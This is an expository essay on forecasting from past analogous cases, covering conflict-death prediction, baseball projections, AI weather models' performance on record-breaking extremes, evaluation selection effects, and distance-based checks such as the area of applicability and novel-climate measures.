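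The researchers devised their own measure for scoring forecasts of rises and falls. They chose one of its settings because it gave the highest score to a bold but accurate forecast in an invented example, so the measure partly reflects their view of a good forecast. They report that other settings and a different measure led to the same conclusions. Forecasts were significantly worse when the researchers used only the one, three or five best matches, or chose cases at random.

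Rescaling causes the program's most obvious failures. After rescaling, a country with a few deaths in a single month has the same shape as one with thousands in a single month. Shape finder overpredicted deaths for countries such as Spain, the United Kingdom and Papua New Guinea, where one small peak stood among zeros. It did better for countries with long and active conflicts, such as Afghanistan, Colombia and the Philippines. Errors in the data can also create false shapes. An earlier version of the dataset recorded 30,000 deaths in Ethiopia on one day, although they had occurred over five months. Rescaling a series with such a spike flattens everything around it.

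In *The geometry of conflict* (2026), Schincariol extended the method to areas about 55 km across in Africa and the Middle East. The program groups neighboring areas that had deaths in the past year into zones, and matches the pattern of deaths in space and time. The distance between two patterns is the least work needed to turn one into the other, counting how many deaths have to move and how far. The program also tries each pattern in four orientations, because a war that spreads northwest may resemble one that spread northeast.

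Schincariol first checked the assumption the method depends on and found that, across the whole record, the closer two patterns were, the more alike their later histories tended to be. He then forecast deaths in 111 zones over four half-years in 2022 and 2023. His forecasts of total deaths per zone were clearly more accurate on average than those from ViEWS. For single areas, the new method was better in 62 percent of cases, but often only slightly. On the border of Kenya and Somalia, for example, 7 areas had more than seven deaths, while ViEWS predicted 19 such areas and the new method predicted 8. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because ViEWS's designers optimized it for forecasts up to 36 months ahead.

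Most of the improvement came from zones where ViEWS had predicted too many deaths. Where deaths more than tripled, both methods predicted far too few. Neither version of the matching method can forecast a war in a place that has been peaceful, because a year without deaths matches every other year without deaths. In the country data, 86 percent of these years were followed by another 12 months without deaths, so the best guess is zero, which misses every new war. Around 10 percent of deaths in the regional study came from outbreaks outside the active zones.

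Adding more information has not solved this problem. *Predicting Intra-State Conflict Onset* compares sequences of political events. The sequences that came before peace were much alike, but those before a new conflict varied widely, so a new conflict had no typical past case to match. The researchers instead measured how far a sequence was from the typical peaceful one, and their forecasts one and two months ahead were more than 75 percent accurate. But the test included all the conflict sequences and only a sample of the peaceful ones. If 1 percent of real months precede a new conflict, and the method is right 75 percent of the time for both kinds of month, about 97 percent of its alarms will be false.

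*Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization* (2025), also from Trinity College Dublin, reports that models using only recent deaths matched or beat more complex ones in several countries. Structural variables such as economic conditions often added little, and some made forecasts worse. These variables change slowly, so they can help explain why a country is prone to war but not predict the month when fighting will increase. In the Complexity Science Hub's *Data-Driven Analysis Reveals Three Archetypes of Armed Conflicts* (2026), researchers sorted African conflicts into three types using more than 20 years of data on violence, climate, geography and economics. The types were consistent, but knowing a conflict's type was of limited help in forecasting its intensity, length or deaths.

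### Baseball careers

Baseball is unusually well suited to matching cases because its rules change little and its records cover thousands of careers in detail. Nate Silver's forecasting system PECOTA, which the publisher Baseball Prospectus introduced in 2003, compares a player with past players of the same age by batting or pitching statistics, position, height and weight. It bases its forecast on how the careers of similar players continued. Hundreds of forecasts can be scored every season.

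PECOTA was competitive with other systems, but its features left out things a person can see by watching a young player. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Silver compared PECOTA's 2006 list of the 100 best prospects with one from the magazine *Baseball America*, whose writers also drew on the opinions of scouts. By the end of 2011, the players on PECOTA's list had contributed 546 wins to their teams, compared with 630 for those on the magazine's list.

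### What the successes have in common

| Application | Library | What has to match | Forecast range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 275 projects in nine datasets | Features known at the start | One project |
| Influenza | 938 weeks in 21 regions | Recent numbers of cases | 1 to 10 weeks |
| Conflict by country | Monthly deaths since 1989 | 8 to 12 months of deaths | 12 months |
| Conflict by zone | Monthly deaths since 1989 | A year of deaths in space and time | 6 months |
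| Baseball | Thousands of careers | Statistics, age, position and build | One or more seasons |

The influenza and conflict forecasts find similar cases by comparing recent values of the quantity they predict. This keeps the number of features low and makes it much easier to decide which ones matter. The forecasts also cover short periods, so the conditions that produced the match have little time to change. In most of these fields, new outcomes arrive every week, month or season, so researchers can find and correct problems such as flat forecasts or overreactions to small peaks.

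Software has the smallest libraries, averaging about 31 projects per dataset, and the least consistent results. The earlier distance formula puts the nearest of 30 independent cases about 0.32 of the typical range away if three features vary independently, and 0.71 away if ten do. A manager with ten such features and 30 past projects has no close match, so the forecast depends heavily on the weight given to each difference between projects.

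Five applications are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. They are also a favorable sample, since researchers are more likely to publish a method that works.

### Why a handful of outcomes cannot teach similarity

If a forecaster has only a few past outcomes, many different similarity functions will fit them equally well. Suppose three past cases succeeded and three failed, and the forecaster compares them on 50 yes-or-no features. All the features are irrelevant, and each is equally likely to be yes or no in every case. A given feature has a one in 32 chance (2/2⁶) of separating the successes from the failures perfectly, and the chance that at least one of the 50 does so is 80 percent. A forecaster who searches for the feature that matters will therefore probably find one that fits the past cases perfectly but doesn't help predict new ones. With 30 cases, the chance that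 any of the 50 features fits perfectly falls below one in ten million.

Combinations of features make the problem worse. Ten features form 1,023 subsets, and the one that performs best on a small library may do so by luck. Testing each case against the others does not remove this error if the forecaster has already used all the cases to pick the subset. Comparing cases in pairs doesn't help much either, because ten cases form 45 pairs but still have only ten outcomes, and one unusual case affects nine of the pairs.

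Choosing between just two similarity functions also requires many outcomes. If the two are equally good, a given one has a 3 percent chance of being more accurate in five cases out of five, so anything less than that would be weak evidence. A function that is more accurate in 60 percent of cases overall has only an 8 percent chance of being more accurate in all five. A forecaster would need about 150 scored forecasts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that advantage at the usual 5 percent significance level.

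Shepperd and Schofield found on two datasets that accuracy began to level off at about ten projects, but this doesn't show that ten are enough to learn which features matter. Shape finder avoids this problem by estimating very little. The researchers behind it chose its two main settings using forecasts for every country in 2021.

A forecaster with few outcomes can instead take the similarity function from another source. Climate researchers learn it from simulations, and CASEY relied on a causal model of the heart. Someone who compares AI with a few earlier technologies has neither, and has to use judgment to choose the relevant features.

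## Can past cases forecast an event outside the record?

Most of the methods described so far predict an outcome by averaging past ones. An average cannot be larger than the largest number in it, so these methods cannot forecast a value above the highest in the record, even when the forecaster knows which features matter.

### The range limit of averaging

Suppose a forecast is a weighted average of past outcomes y_i, with weights w_i that are never negative and add up to 1. Replacing every outcome with the largest one, y_max, can only raise the total, so

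Σ w_i y_i ≤ Σ w_i y_max = y_max.

The same argument gives a lower limit. Both limits apply to copying the nearest neighbor, simplex projection and the similarity-weighted average, regardless of the distance measure or the length of the library.

Probability forecasts from analogs have the same problem. If none of the matched outcomes broke the record, the forecast probability of a new record is zero. This is wrong even in a stable climate. If the climate is stable and each July is independent of the others, any of 44 Julys is equally likely to be the hottest, so after 43 Julys the next one has a 2.3 percent chance of setting a record. In a warming climate the chance is higher. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, note that hot records over land now fall several times more often than they would in a stable climate.

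Some methods can forecast a value higher than the largest past outcome. Suppose the library contains three heatwaves. In heatwave A, the temperature rose from 34 °C on the first day to 35 °C on the second, in B from 35 to 37 °C, and in C from 36 to 39 °C. A new heatwave starts today at 38 °C.

| Method | Forecast for tomorrow (°C) | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Average the three second days | 37 | Tomorrow will be like a typical second day |
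| Copy the second day of C, the nearest case | 39 | 38 °C leads to the same result as 36 °C |
| Add C's change to today's temperature | 41 | The rise does not depend on the starting temperature |
| Fit a line through the three cases | 43 | Each extra degree today still adds two degrees tomorrow |

The fitted line is also a weighted sum of past outcomes, but its weights are −1.17 for A, 0.33 for B and 1.83 for C. The negative weight takes the forecast outside the range. A constructed analog does the same. Weights of −1 on A and 2 on C reproduce today's 38 °C exactly and also give a forecast of 43 °C.

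The library contains no first day above 36 °C, so it cannot show whether 41 or 43 °C is the better forecast. Dry soil might make the heat build faster than before, or a sea breeze might stop it. As with constructed analogs, large weights of opposite sign also magnify random errors. Here, an error of 1 °C in each past outcome becomes 2.2 °C in the line's forecast. With the limit gone, nothing else bounds the forecast, so adding C's rise of 3 °C every day for ten days would take the temperature to 68 °C.

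### Lorenz's two kinds of prediction

An event can also lie outside the record because conditions have changed. In his 1975 paper on climate, Lorenz distinguished two kinds of prediction. He defined climate as the statistics of the weather over a long but finite period. A prediction of the first kind is about how those statistics will change over time, for example whether the next century will be colder than this one. A prediction of the second kind is about how they would differ under other conditions, such as a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Predicting the effect of that doubling is not a forecast for any particular century unless someone also predicts that the carbon dioxide will double.

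Past cases are better suited to the first kind. Slow parts of the system, such as sea-surface temperatures and ice sheets, keep the near future close to the present. Lorenz remarked that a forecaster could almost surely make an excellent forecast for a century ahead by predicting that the next ice age would not yet have begun. For the second kind, a record from an unchanged climate contains no relevant case, so the forecaster needs a model of how the system responds that holds in conditions nobody has observed. Lorenz pointed out that some simple climate models used the Earth's temperature to calculate how much sunlight it reflects, with a relation that fitted the data. But all the standard observations came from a warm period between ice ages, and the relation might not hold during an ice age.

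He also concluded that the more predictable a climate is in the first sense, the harder it is to predict in the second. Slow swings make the next decade easier to forecast, but they make any single decade unrepresentative, so the effect of a changed condition is harder to separate from the swings. For example, if each year's temperature has a correlation of 0.9 with the year before, this year's temperature is a good guide to next year's. But the average of 190 such years is only about as reliable as the average of 10 independent ones, so measuring the effect of the carbon dioxide would take a very long record or a very long simulation.

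### Removing the strongest storms

AI weather models are the best-tested case of learning from the past, partly because researchers can control which past the models see. Most are trained on ERA5, an ECMWF reanalysis, to predict how the atmosphere changes over the next 6 or 12 hours. They do not average stored outcomes, so the arithmetic limit does not apply to them, but researchers still have to test whether the rules they learn hold outside the training data. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, describe a discouraging early test from 2019 on Lorenz's 1963 model. A neural network reproduced the attractor almost perfectly after training on all of it, but did very badly on any part that the researchers had left out.

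Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran a similar experiment on the real atmosphere. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They trained an AI model called FourCastNet on five versions of the data from 1979 to 2015:

- the full data;
- the data without any map in which the pressure at sea level fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which removed roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, and a quarter of the maps;
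- the data without an equal number of randomly chosen maps, none of them showing a strong cyclone;
- the data without the strong cyclones of the Western Pacific;
- the data without the strong cyclones of the North Atlantic.

They trained five networks on each version, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the highest. In ERA5, this meant a pressure below 970 hPa.

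The networks trained on strong cyclones forecast the falling pressure fairly well, though their predicted storms were somewhat too weak. Removing a random quarter of the training maps made little difference. The networks trained without strong cyclones failed. If the forecast began while a storm was still weak, they predicted that it would deepen for about a day, then more slowly near 988 hPa, and barely fall below 980. If it began after the storm had passed that threshold, they predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the networks trained on the full data and on the randomly reduced data reached Category 5 pressure. Those from the networks trained without strong cyclones stayed above 980 hPa for all five days, so a warning based on them would have been for a moderate Category 3 storm.

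The usual scores didn't show the problem, because these networks forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones as well as the networks trained on the full data did. Physical inconsistency doesn't explain the failure, because the networks trained on the full data violated the balance between wind and pressure near the storm's center just as badly.

Training on strong cyclones in one ocean helped the networks forecast them in another. Networks trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones, but with strong cyclones from elsewhere, predicted that all the Western Pacific test storms would intensify, and for many they predicted pressures well below 970 hPa. In 3 of the 13 cases they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. Networks trained without strong North Atlantic cyclones also benefited somewhat from those in other regions. Storms outside the tropics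 did not help, although the training data contained many with pressures under 988 hPa. Those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw it from condensing water vapor, and the two types have different wind patterns around their centers.

The experiment covers one model and one type of event, and a later experiment on rainfall had a different result. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), Tsao, Chaney and colleagues withheld the 96 most extreme stretches of storm rainfall over southeast Texas, including Hurricane Harvey, and trained a generative model on the rest. Given the first hours of a withheld storm, the model produced 32 possible continuations. For a typical storm, about a third of these matched both the true duration and the peak intensity to within a factor of 1.25. But the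 researchers had also set the model to produce an extreme storm, so the result shows that a model can generate realistic storms beyond its training range, not that it could predict which storms would become extreme.

### Records of heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested far more events without retraining any model. They took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 as the records for each calendar month in every land grid cell outside Antarctica. Weather in 2020 broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. The researchers compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast. All four are deterministic, meaning they give one value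 and no probabilities.

Over all days, the AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES, but on record-breaking occasions HRES was more accurate at almost every forecast range, most clearly in the first few days. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity. Their errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. Zhang and colleagues argued that this happens because AI models essentially interpolate between past weather patterns, while the equations in a physical model apply at any temperature. They expected probabilistic AI models to have similar trouble because those models train on the same data.

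### Why an ideal forecast looks too low

A forecast's errors can grow with the size of the record even if the forecast has no cap. Suppose that on many days the best available information gives a bell curve for the next day's temperature, with an average of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The single forecast with the smallest squared error on average is 38 °C for all of these days. The table shows how this forecast appears to perform if an evaluator keeps only the hottest outcomes.

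| Days kept | Share of all days | Average observed temperature (°C) | Average error of the forecast (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 38.0 | 0 |
| Above 40 °C | 16% | 41.1 | −3.1 |
| Above 42 °C | 2.3% | 42.7 | −4.7 |
| Above 44 °C | 0.13% | 44.6 | −6.6 |

The forecast stayed the same, an average over all possible outcomes, but the evaluator discarded the lower ones. Van Velthoven and colleagues proved that this creates an apparent error for any distribution with outcomes on both sides of the threshold. For a given forecast, raising the threshold never reduces that error.

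This selection effect also rewards exaggeration. Adding 3 °C to every forecast would nearly remove the error on days above 40 °C, but would make the forecasts 3 °C too high overall. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes the extreme case, where the public judges forecasters only after a catastrophe and "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasters then face no penalty for an exaggerated warning, because nobody checks it if the catastrophe doesn't occur.

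The effect does not hurt all forecasts equally. Developers usually train deterministic AI models to minimize squared error, which pulls their forecasts toward the average of the possible outcomes. HRES is a single run of a physical model, and nothing pulls it toward that average. Suppose such a run has a correlation of 0.8 with the actual temperature, and both vary around normal with a standard deviation of 5 °C. The forecast with the lowest average squared error that can be made from the run moves only 80 percent of the way from normal to the run's value, the same partial adjustment that helps when copying a matched software project. The adjusted forecast and the raw run contain the same information. Over all days, the adjusted forecast has a typical error of 3.0 °C and the raw run 3.2 °C, but on days that turn out 10 °C above normal, the adjusted forecast has a typical error of 4.3 °C and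 the raw run only 3.6 °C.

There is evidence that something like this happened with HRES. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with the average of ECMWF's ensemble, a set of 50 physical forecasts from slightly different starting states. On days with record heat, HRES was above this average in more than 80 percent of cases and had a much smaller error. Both forecasts come from physical models, so AI doesn't explain the gap.

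Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the selection effect. In one check they kept only the cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still did better. Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar check for heat in 2020, on a coarser grid and with forecasts two days ahead. The AI models were more accurate when judged against ERA5, and HRES was more accurate when judged against the analysis from which it starts its forecasts. Zhang and colleagues had used the HRES analysis in their check, but GraphCast's developers had tuned that version to the same analysis, so the choice of reference data may not explain all of GraphCast's disadvantage.

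### Ensembles beyond the record

A fairer test is whether a forecast gives a reasonable probability to a record, and two studies of October 2026 tried this with probabilistic AI models. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of them with ECMWF's ensemble over land in 2022. Their main score for heat and wind was

∫_u^∞ [F(z) − 1(x ≤ z)]² dz.

Here u is the old record, x is the observed value and F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most z. The term 1(x ≤ z) equals 1 if x ≤ z and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A forecast scores worse if it gave too little probability to a record that occurred or too much to one that did not. Every day counts toward the score, including days without a record, so exaggerating the chance of a record does not improve it.

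For heat records two days ahead, the AI models' scores were 18–34 percent lower (better) than the physical ensemble's, and for cold records 34–41 percent lower. At ten days the advantage was only 2–10 percent for heat and 9–17 percent for cold. The researchers then raised the threshold to two standard deviations beyond the old record, based on how much the monthly extreme varies from year to year. At this threshold, the AI models' advantage for heat two days ahead was 55–62 percent. For wind two days ahead, three of the models beat the physical ensemble by 16–19 percent at the old record, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29 percent worse. At the higher threshold ten days ahead, two of those three were about 5 percent worse than the physical ensemble.

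The large lead on extreme heat is less convincing than the results for cold. Only 28 combinations of place and time went that far beyond the heat record, and some probably belonged to the same heatwave. Most of the improvement came from days without such heat. The physical ensemble had predicted it about eight times as often as it occurred, so the AI models gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 occasions when it did occur, WeatherNext 2, one of the best models, scored 18 percent worse than the physical ensemble on a measure that covers the whole range of temperatures. Looking only at those 28 brings the selection effect back, so this doesn't show that WeatherNext 2 was the worse forecaster, but there is little direct evidence that it handles extreme records well. For cold, all four models also beat the physical ensemble at two days on the deep cold records that did occur.

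Wessel and colleagues studied only heat, up to five days ahead, using WeatherNext 2 and the full version of GenCast. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability it gave a record and the outcome (1 if the record fell, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24 percent lower than the physical ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21 percent lower. Correcting the physical ensemble statistically, as weather services often do, lowered its score by 14 percent. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, 39 to 45 percent of heat records were hotter than all 50 members of the uncorrected ensemble. For the two AI models, the figure was 9 to 21 percent, and the correction brought the physical ensemble down to a similar level. In London in July 2022, the temperature exceeded every physical forecast made 36 and 12 hours ahead.

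Both studies found that the result depends on which dataset is treated as the truth. In 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records and the HRES analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Wessel and colleagues used the HRES analysis for their main results. With ERA5 as the truth, the physical ensemble was better at some forecast times at predicting whether a record would be broken. They therefore compared the forecasts with data from 5,778 weather stations, and the AI models again did better, by 7 to 19 percent depending on the model and the time of day. Even so, about half of the station records were hotter than every AI forecast.

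The weakness in wind also appears in forecasts of tropical cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on the storms of 2025. For about 90 percent of the 41 storms they could compare, FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's true position than the physical ensemble did. But its strongest winds were too weak, as were GenCast's, while the physical ensemble came closer. The developers trained both AI models on ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds, and later tuning to the HRES analysis did not remove the bias.

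### A new value or a new kind of event

The November 2026 review by Messori and colleagues still gives physical models the advantage on record-breaking events. It covers 73 peer-reviewed studies, only a handful of which deal with records, and leaves out preprints, so it excludes the October replies. Almost all the record tests it includes used deterministic models trained on squared error, the kind that the selection effect penalizes most. Messori and colleagues therefore consider it an open question whether ensembles can extrapolate, and they would not be surprised if AI models gained further ground soon. The case for physical models is stronger on intensity. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the American High Plains and the temperature fell by 13.8 °C in ten seconds. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and position better than physical models did, but they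 did not reproduce the sharp drop.

Part of the dispute comes from how "record" is defined. All three record studies defined records separately for each place and calendar month, so a hot March day can break a record and still be cooler than an ordinary July day there. The data for a model trained on the whole globe may include thousands of similar days. The atmosphere can also be in an unfamiliar state without breaking any record, as Van Velthoven and colleagues point out. The hundreds of thousands of records in these studies therefore mostly test forecasts of values that are new for one place and month, and provide much less evidence about situations that are new everywhere.

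Forecasts of values new to a region can be very good. In 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the largest amount in the region's training data, and two AI models predicted it up to eight days ahead. Messori and colleagues report that the researchers who studied the case attribute this success to similar storms elsewhere in the world, and call this transfer "translocation". The cyclone networks likewise used storms from one ocean to forecast those in another. When Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical cyclones in every ocean from the training data, no similar storms were left to learn from, and the forecasts failed. Wessel and colleagues, who concluded that AI ensembles are better at forecasting record heat, say their results do not rule out such failures and recommend more experiments that remove events from the training data.

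A forecaster who uses analogs can also search records from other places, as Shape finder does with wars in other countries. This helps only if the same process is at work in both places. The storms outside the tropics had pressures as low as a Category 5 cyclone's, so a nearest-neighbor search on pressure alone would have returned them as close matches, even though a different process drives them.

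## How can one tell that the nearest past case is too far away?

A forecast can be poor even when the analog distance is small. A large distance is a more reliable warning, but the forecaster must still decide how large is too large. It helps to separate the errors that distance can measure from those it cannot.

### Three sources of error

Suppose a forecaster predicts a river's peak level from the rainfall in past storms (all numbers are invented). In the most similar past storm, 60 mm of rain fell and the river rose to 2.0 meters. Today 80 mm falls and the river reaches 3.2 meters, so the forecast was 1.2 meters too low:

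- The extra 20 mm of rain added 0.4 meters.
- The soil was dry then and is soaked now, which added 0.5 meters. The library contains no record of soil moisture.
- A new suburb upstream sends rainwater into the river faster, which added 0.3 meters.

In general, let a and x be the recorded features of the past case and the new one, and v and u their unrecorded features. Let g be the rule that linked features to outcomes then, and f the rule that does so now. The forecaster copies the old outcome, g(a, v), but the new one will be f(x, u). The error is

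g(a, v) − f(x, u) = [f(a, u) − f(x, u)] + [f(a, v) − f(a, u)] + [g(a, v) − f(a, v)].

The first bracket is the mismatch in the recorded features (−0.4 meters in the river example), the second is the effect of features left out, including luck (−0.5 meters), and the third is the change in the rules (−0.3 meters).

Distance limits only the first bracket:

|f(a, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ K d(a, x).

K is the largest change in the outcome per unit of distance. If an extra millimeter of rain never raises the peak by more than 0.02 meters, a 20-millimeter mismatch causes an error of at most 0.4 meters. In a chaotic system, K grows with the forecast interval. For small mismatches, K is the largest factor by which the Jacobian matrix can stretch them.

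A forecaster can estimate K by taking pairs of past cases and dividing the difference in their outcomes by the distance between them. Suppose another storm brought 90 mm of rain and a peak of 2.9 meters. With K = 0.02, today's peak should be between 1.6 and 2.4 meters based on the 60 mm storm, but between 2.7 and 3.1 meters based on the 90 mm storm. These ranges don't overlap, so either K is too low or the two storms differed in something besides rainfall.

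The largest ratio in a library is only a rough guide to K. It may be too high, because two nearly identical cases can have different outcomes by chance. It may also be too low for a target outside the library, where the river may burst its banks or a dam may overflow. An estimate made close to the target can also fail farther away. When Platzer and colleagues tested their error formula on Lorenz's 1963 model, it worked well throughout for the 10th-nearest analog but became inaccurate for the 100th-nearest after about 0.7 model time units.

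No distance measure, however weighted, can detect the other two errors, because the forecaster calculates distance from a and x alone. If the library had contained a storm with exactly 80 mm of rain, the distance would have been zero and the forecast would still have been 0.8 meters too low. Recording soil moisture or paved area would move those effects into the first bracket, where distance can measure them, but each added feature can raise the dimension and make close matches rarer.

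### Testing distance against past errors

A forecaster can find out how error depends on distance without knowing K. The forecaster treats each past case in turn as the target, with the others as the library, and records the distance to the nearest case and the error of the resulting forecast. The forecaster then plots error against distance. Here is an invented result for the river, with several features combined into one distance.

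| Distance to nearest case | Number of past forecasts | Typical error of analog forecast (m) | Typical error of climatology (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.5 | 40 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.5–1.0 | 35 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 1.0–1.5 | 15 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 1.5–2.0 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Above 2.0 | 0 | – | – |

The analog forecast is better than climatology at a distance of 0.7 but worse at 1.2, so a nearest case 1.2 away is too far to be worth copying. There are only three forecasts at 1.8, too few to judge, and no evidence at 2.5. Both methods have to be tested on the same cases, because cases without close neighbors are often unusual ones that climatology also forecasts badly. Van den Dool found that an analog had to be within about 40 meters of the target state to beat persistence, which is a similar threshold.

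At very small distances, the past and present cases barely differ in their recorded features, so the error comes mostly from luck and omitted features. If forecasts at a distance of 0.3 usually miss by 0.3 meters but this year miss by 0.8 meters, the rules or some unrecorded feature may have changed, though the forecaster can learn this only after the outcomes are known.

The forecaster can also check whether the target is unusually isolated. Suppose the target and 99 past cases all come from the same unchanging source, and the forecaster measures the distance from each of the 100 to its nearest neighbor among the others. The target has a 1 percent chance of having the largest distance. A target with a larger distance than every past case is therefore probably something new. But a target can pass this check and still have no useful match, because even the usual distances are large in a system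 with many dimensions.

These tests are misleading if they are easier than the real task. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, predicted the number of plant species across South America from survey sites clustered in a few areas. When they withheld sites at random, most had close neighbors left in the data, and the typical error was 24 species. When they instead withheld groups of sites, chosen to be about as far from the remaining sites as places across the continent are from the survey sites, the error rose to 33. The model accounted for 71 percent of the variation between sites in the first test but only 47 percent in the second.

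### The area of applicability

Ecologists often train a model on field samples and then use it to map a whole continent or the world. One global map of soil nematodes, a kind of tiny worm, covered central Africa and northeast Asia although the training data contained no samples from either. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a way to identify the places where such a model has too little to go on. They call the remainder the area of applicability, and find it as follows:

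1. Put every feature on a common scale by subtracting its average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each feature by its importance in the model, for example by how much the model's error rises when someone shuffles that feature's values.
3. Measure the distance from the new place to the nearest training sample.
4. Divide it by the average distance between all pairs of training samples. The result is the dissimilarity index.
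5. Calculate the same index for every training sample, using only neighbors from other groups in the cross-validation, the test in which the model predicts one withheld group at a time.
6. Discard outliers among these values, and take the largest remaining one as the threshold.
7. Leave the new place out of the map if its index is above the threshold.

An outlier is a value more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile. For instance, if the middle half of the training samples have indexes between 0.2 and 0.4, the cutoff is 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.7. This cutoff is a convention. Meyer and Pebesma's 2020 draft used the 95th percentile instead, which gave a cutoff of 0.59 rather than 0.64 in their main example.

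Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe, each with 25 to 100 samples. They invented the quantity being mapped, so they knew its true value everywhere. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The true error was on average about the same as the cross-validation error inside the area of applicability, but much larger outside it. In their main example, the mapped quantity ranged from 0 to 1, and the typical error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside.

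In that example, disagreement among the decision trees bore little relation to where the errors were large, whereas the dissimilarity index had a correlation of 0.71 with the size of the error. Trees trained on the same samples can all agree on a wrong answer for an unfamiliar place. The same can happen with analogs, so close agreement among the successors of distant analogs doesn't prove that the forecast is reliable.

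The index predicted the size of the error within the area much less well. Meyer and Pebesma fitted a curve of error against the index for each task, and on average the curve accounted for only 21 percent of the variation in the true error. The simulations also favored the method, because the features fully determined the outcome and the rules never changed. With real data, omitted features can cause large errors at any distance. Meyer and Pebesma therefore call the area of applicability a precondition for reliable predictions and not a guarantee.

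One weakness of the index is that a single isolated sample counts for as much as a dense cluster. *Estimation of local training data point densities* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025) instead counts the training samples within the threshold distance of each new place. On two simulated maps of Europe with 100 samples each, curves based on this count accounted for 74 and 71 percent of the variation in the true error, compared with 57 and 40 percent for curves based on the nearest distance. On a real map of South American plants, parts of the western Amazon had only a few close matches, so the count flagged them but the nearest distance did not.

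### Climates with no present counterpart

To predict how a forest will fare in 2090, ecologists often look for a place that already has the climate expected there. Some future climates have no such counterpart. *A closer look at novel climates* (Mahony, Aitken and colleagues, 2017) develops a measure called sigma dissimilarity to find them. It expresses the difference between two climates relative to year-to-year variation, on the reasoning that plants, animals and people can usually cope with conditions within their local range.

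The first step is to calculate the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of correlations between features:

d² = (a − x)ᵀ C⁻¹ (a − x).

Here a and x are lists of climate variables, and C is the matrix of their variances and covariances from year to year. If the variables are independent, d² is the sum of the squared differences, with each difference measured in standard deviations before squaring.

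When two variables are correlated, values that are unremarkable separately can be very unusual together. *Wetter summers can intensify departures from natural variability in a warming climate* (Mahony and Cannon, 2018) reports a correlation of −0.7 between summer temperature and rainfall at Newcastle in Australia, so hot summers there tend to be dry. If both follow a bell curve, a summer 1.5 standard deviations hotter and 1.5 drier than normal has a distance of 1.6, and about one summer in four is at least that far out. Checked one variable at a time, a summer equally hot but 1.5 standard deviations wetter than normal is no more unusual, but its distance is 3.9, which only about one summer in 1,800 would reach.

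The next step is to allow for the number of dimensions. In one dimension, 68 percent of years lie within a distance of 1 from the average, but in two independent dimensions only 39 percent do. *Effects of dimensionality on distance and probability density in climate space*, a 2014 blog post from the University of British Columbia, compared the years 1951 to 2010 in one coastal climate with their average, using ten dimensions, and found no year within a distance of 1.

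The squared distance from the average follows a chi-square distribution if the variables are independent and normal. For an even number of dimensions D, the probability of exceeding a distance d is

P = e^(−d²/2) Σ_j (d²/2)^j / j!, with j running from 0 to D/2 − 1.

A distance of 4 is extreme in two dimensions but ordinary in ten. In both cases, d²/2 is 8. In two dimensions the sum has one term, so P = e^(−8), or about 0.0003. In ten dimensions it has five terms, so P = e^(−8)(1 + 8 + 32 + 85.3 + 170.7), or about 0.10.

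| | Two dimensions | Ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Typical distance from the average | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Chance that a case is more than 4 from the average | 0.0003 | 0.10 |
| Equivalent sigma level | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Chance that two random cases are more than 4 apart | 0.02 | 0.63 |

The sigma level is the number of standard deviations that would be equally unusual in one dimension. Researchers decide whether a future climate is new by searching for the present climate with the lowest sigma level. *Novel and disappearing climates in the global surface ocean*, which applies the measure to seawater, treats levels of 2 to 4 as moderately novel and those above 4 as extremely novel.

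The last row of the table applies to comparisons between individual cases instead of averages. Two unrelated cases differ more from each other than either does from the average. In ten dimensions, 63 percent of random pairs are more than 4 apart, so a past case at that distance is only a slightly better match than one picked at random. Even when an ordinary distance shows that the target is not unusual, the match may not be useful.

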